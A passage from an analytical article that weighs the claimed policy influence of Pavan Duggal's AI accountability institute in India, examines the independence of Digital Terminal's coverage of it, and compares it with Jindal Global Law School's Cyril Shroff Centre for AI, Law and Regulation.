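Duggal claims more influence than this. According to his Udemy profile, drafts of India's proposed AI legislation "reportedly" include clauses influenced by the Duggal Doctrine, and parliamentary committee reports refer to his ideas several times. The profile also says that the government is actively considering his plan for separate AI boards in different sectors, and that doctoral students are analysing his principle on liability. It does not identify any of the drafts, reports or dissertations.

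Some of these claims are plausible. Duggal has practised cyberlaw for decades, and a parliamentary committee could easily have quoted him. But a reference to Duggal may not be a reference to the institute's work. Similar wording in a bill would not prove the institute's influence either, because much of the Doctrine was already familiar. The best evidence would be a drafting note or committee report that names the Accord or the Doctrine as its source.

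One session at GSAIET 2026 was about progress on the Accord, which gave the organisers a good opportunity to report any uptake. Its only listed speaker was the AI lawyer Saakshar Duggal. Digital Terminal gave the session's title but did not report what progress, if any, he described.

### How reliable is the coverage?

Much of the coverage comes from Digital Terminal, an Indian technology news site. It is probably accurate on basic facts such as dates, venues and programmes. The Week also covered the 2026 summit, which supports that it took place. Digital Terminal is a poor guide to how much the events mattered, because Duggal is the only person it quotes by name in its preview of the IAAF and its reports on the IAAF, the online dialogue and the 2026 summit.

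The site also has friendly ties to Duggal. Its IAAF report includes a photograph of him with Rajeev Ranjan, the site's editor and publisher. Ranjan also interviewed Duggal at the event for Digital Terminal's *Exclusive Chat with Dr. Pavan Duggal on Building Accountable AI Ecosystems*. Trade editors routinely do this, and there is no evidence that Duggal paid for the coverage. But both articles present "globally recognised Architect of Global AI Accountability" as a plain description of him, though it is close to the title he gives himself.

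The IAAF report also describes the opening session as a sign of "the convergence of state, parliamentary and judicial authority", which its own details do not support. The four guests it names were a law-ministry official, a retired Supreme Court judge, the founder of a counter-terrorism research centre and the director of ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on auditing AI. None was a member of a parliament, and a retired judge no longer has judicial authority.

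Digital Terminal and Duggal's Udemy profile both refer to a "Department of Legislative Affairs", but the ministry's department is called the Legislative Department, as it is in the organisers' own speaker list. The shared error suggests that the site and the profile probably drew on the same publicity. If so, their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation.

### How does another centre compare?

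The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, part of Jindal Global Law School near Delhi, offers a comparison. It is also young and holds many panels, but its *Newsletter on AI, Law & Regulation* (2026) reports more than six policy submissions in the centre's first six months. The centre also names its director, staff and working-paper authors. In one submission, it argued that a government plan to make AI developers pay royalties for copyrighted training material was impractical and could drive more authors behind paywalls. The centre says the IT ministry addressed several of its comments in the final rules on AI-generated content. This is the centre's own account, and an institute with one known officer could hardly be expected to match the output of a centre backed by a university and chaired by a leading law-firm partner. Still, a signed comment on a single draft rule takes few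 resources, and none from Duggal's institute has come to light.
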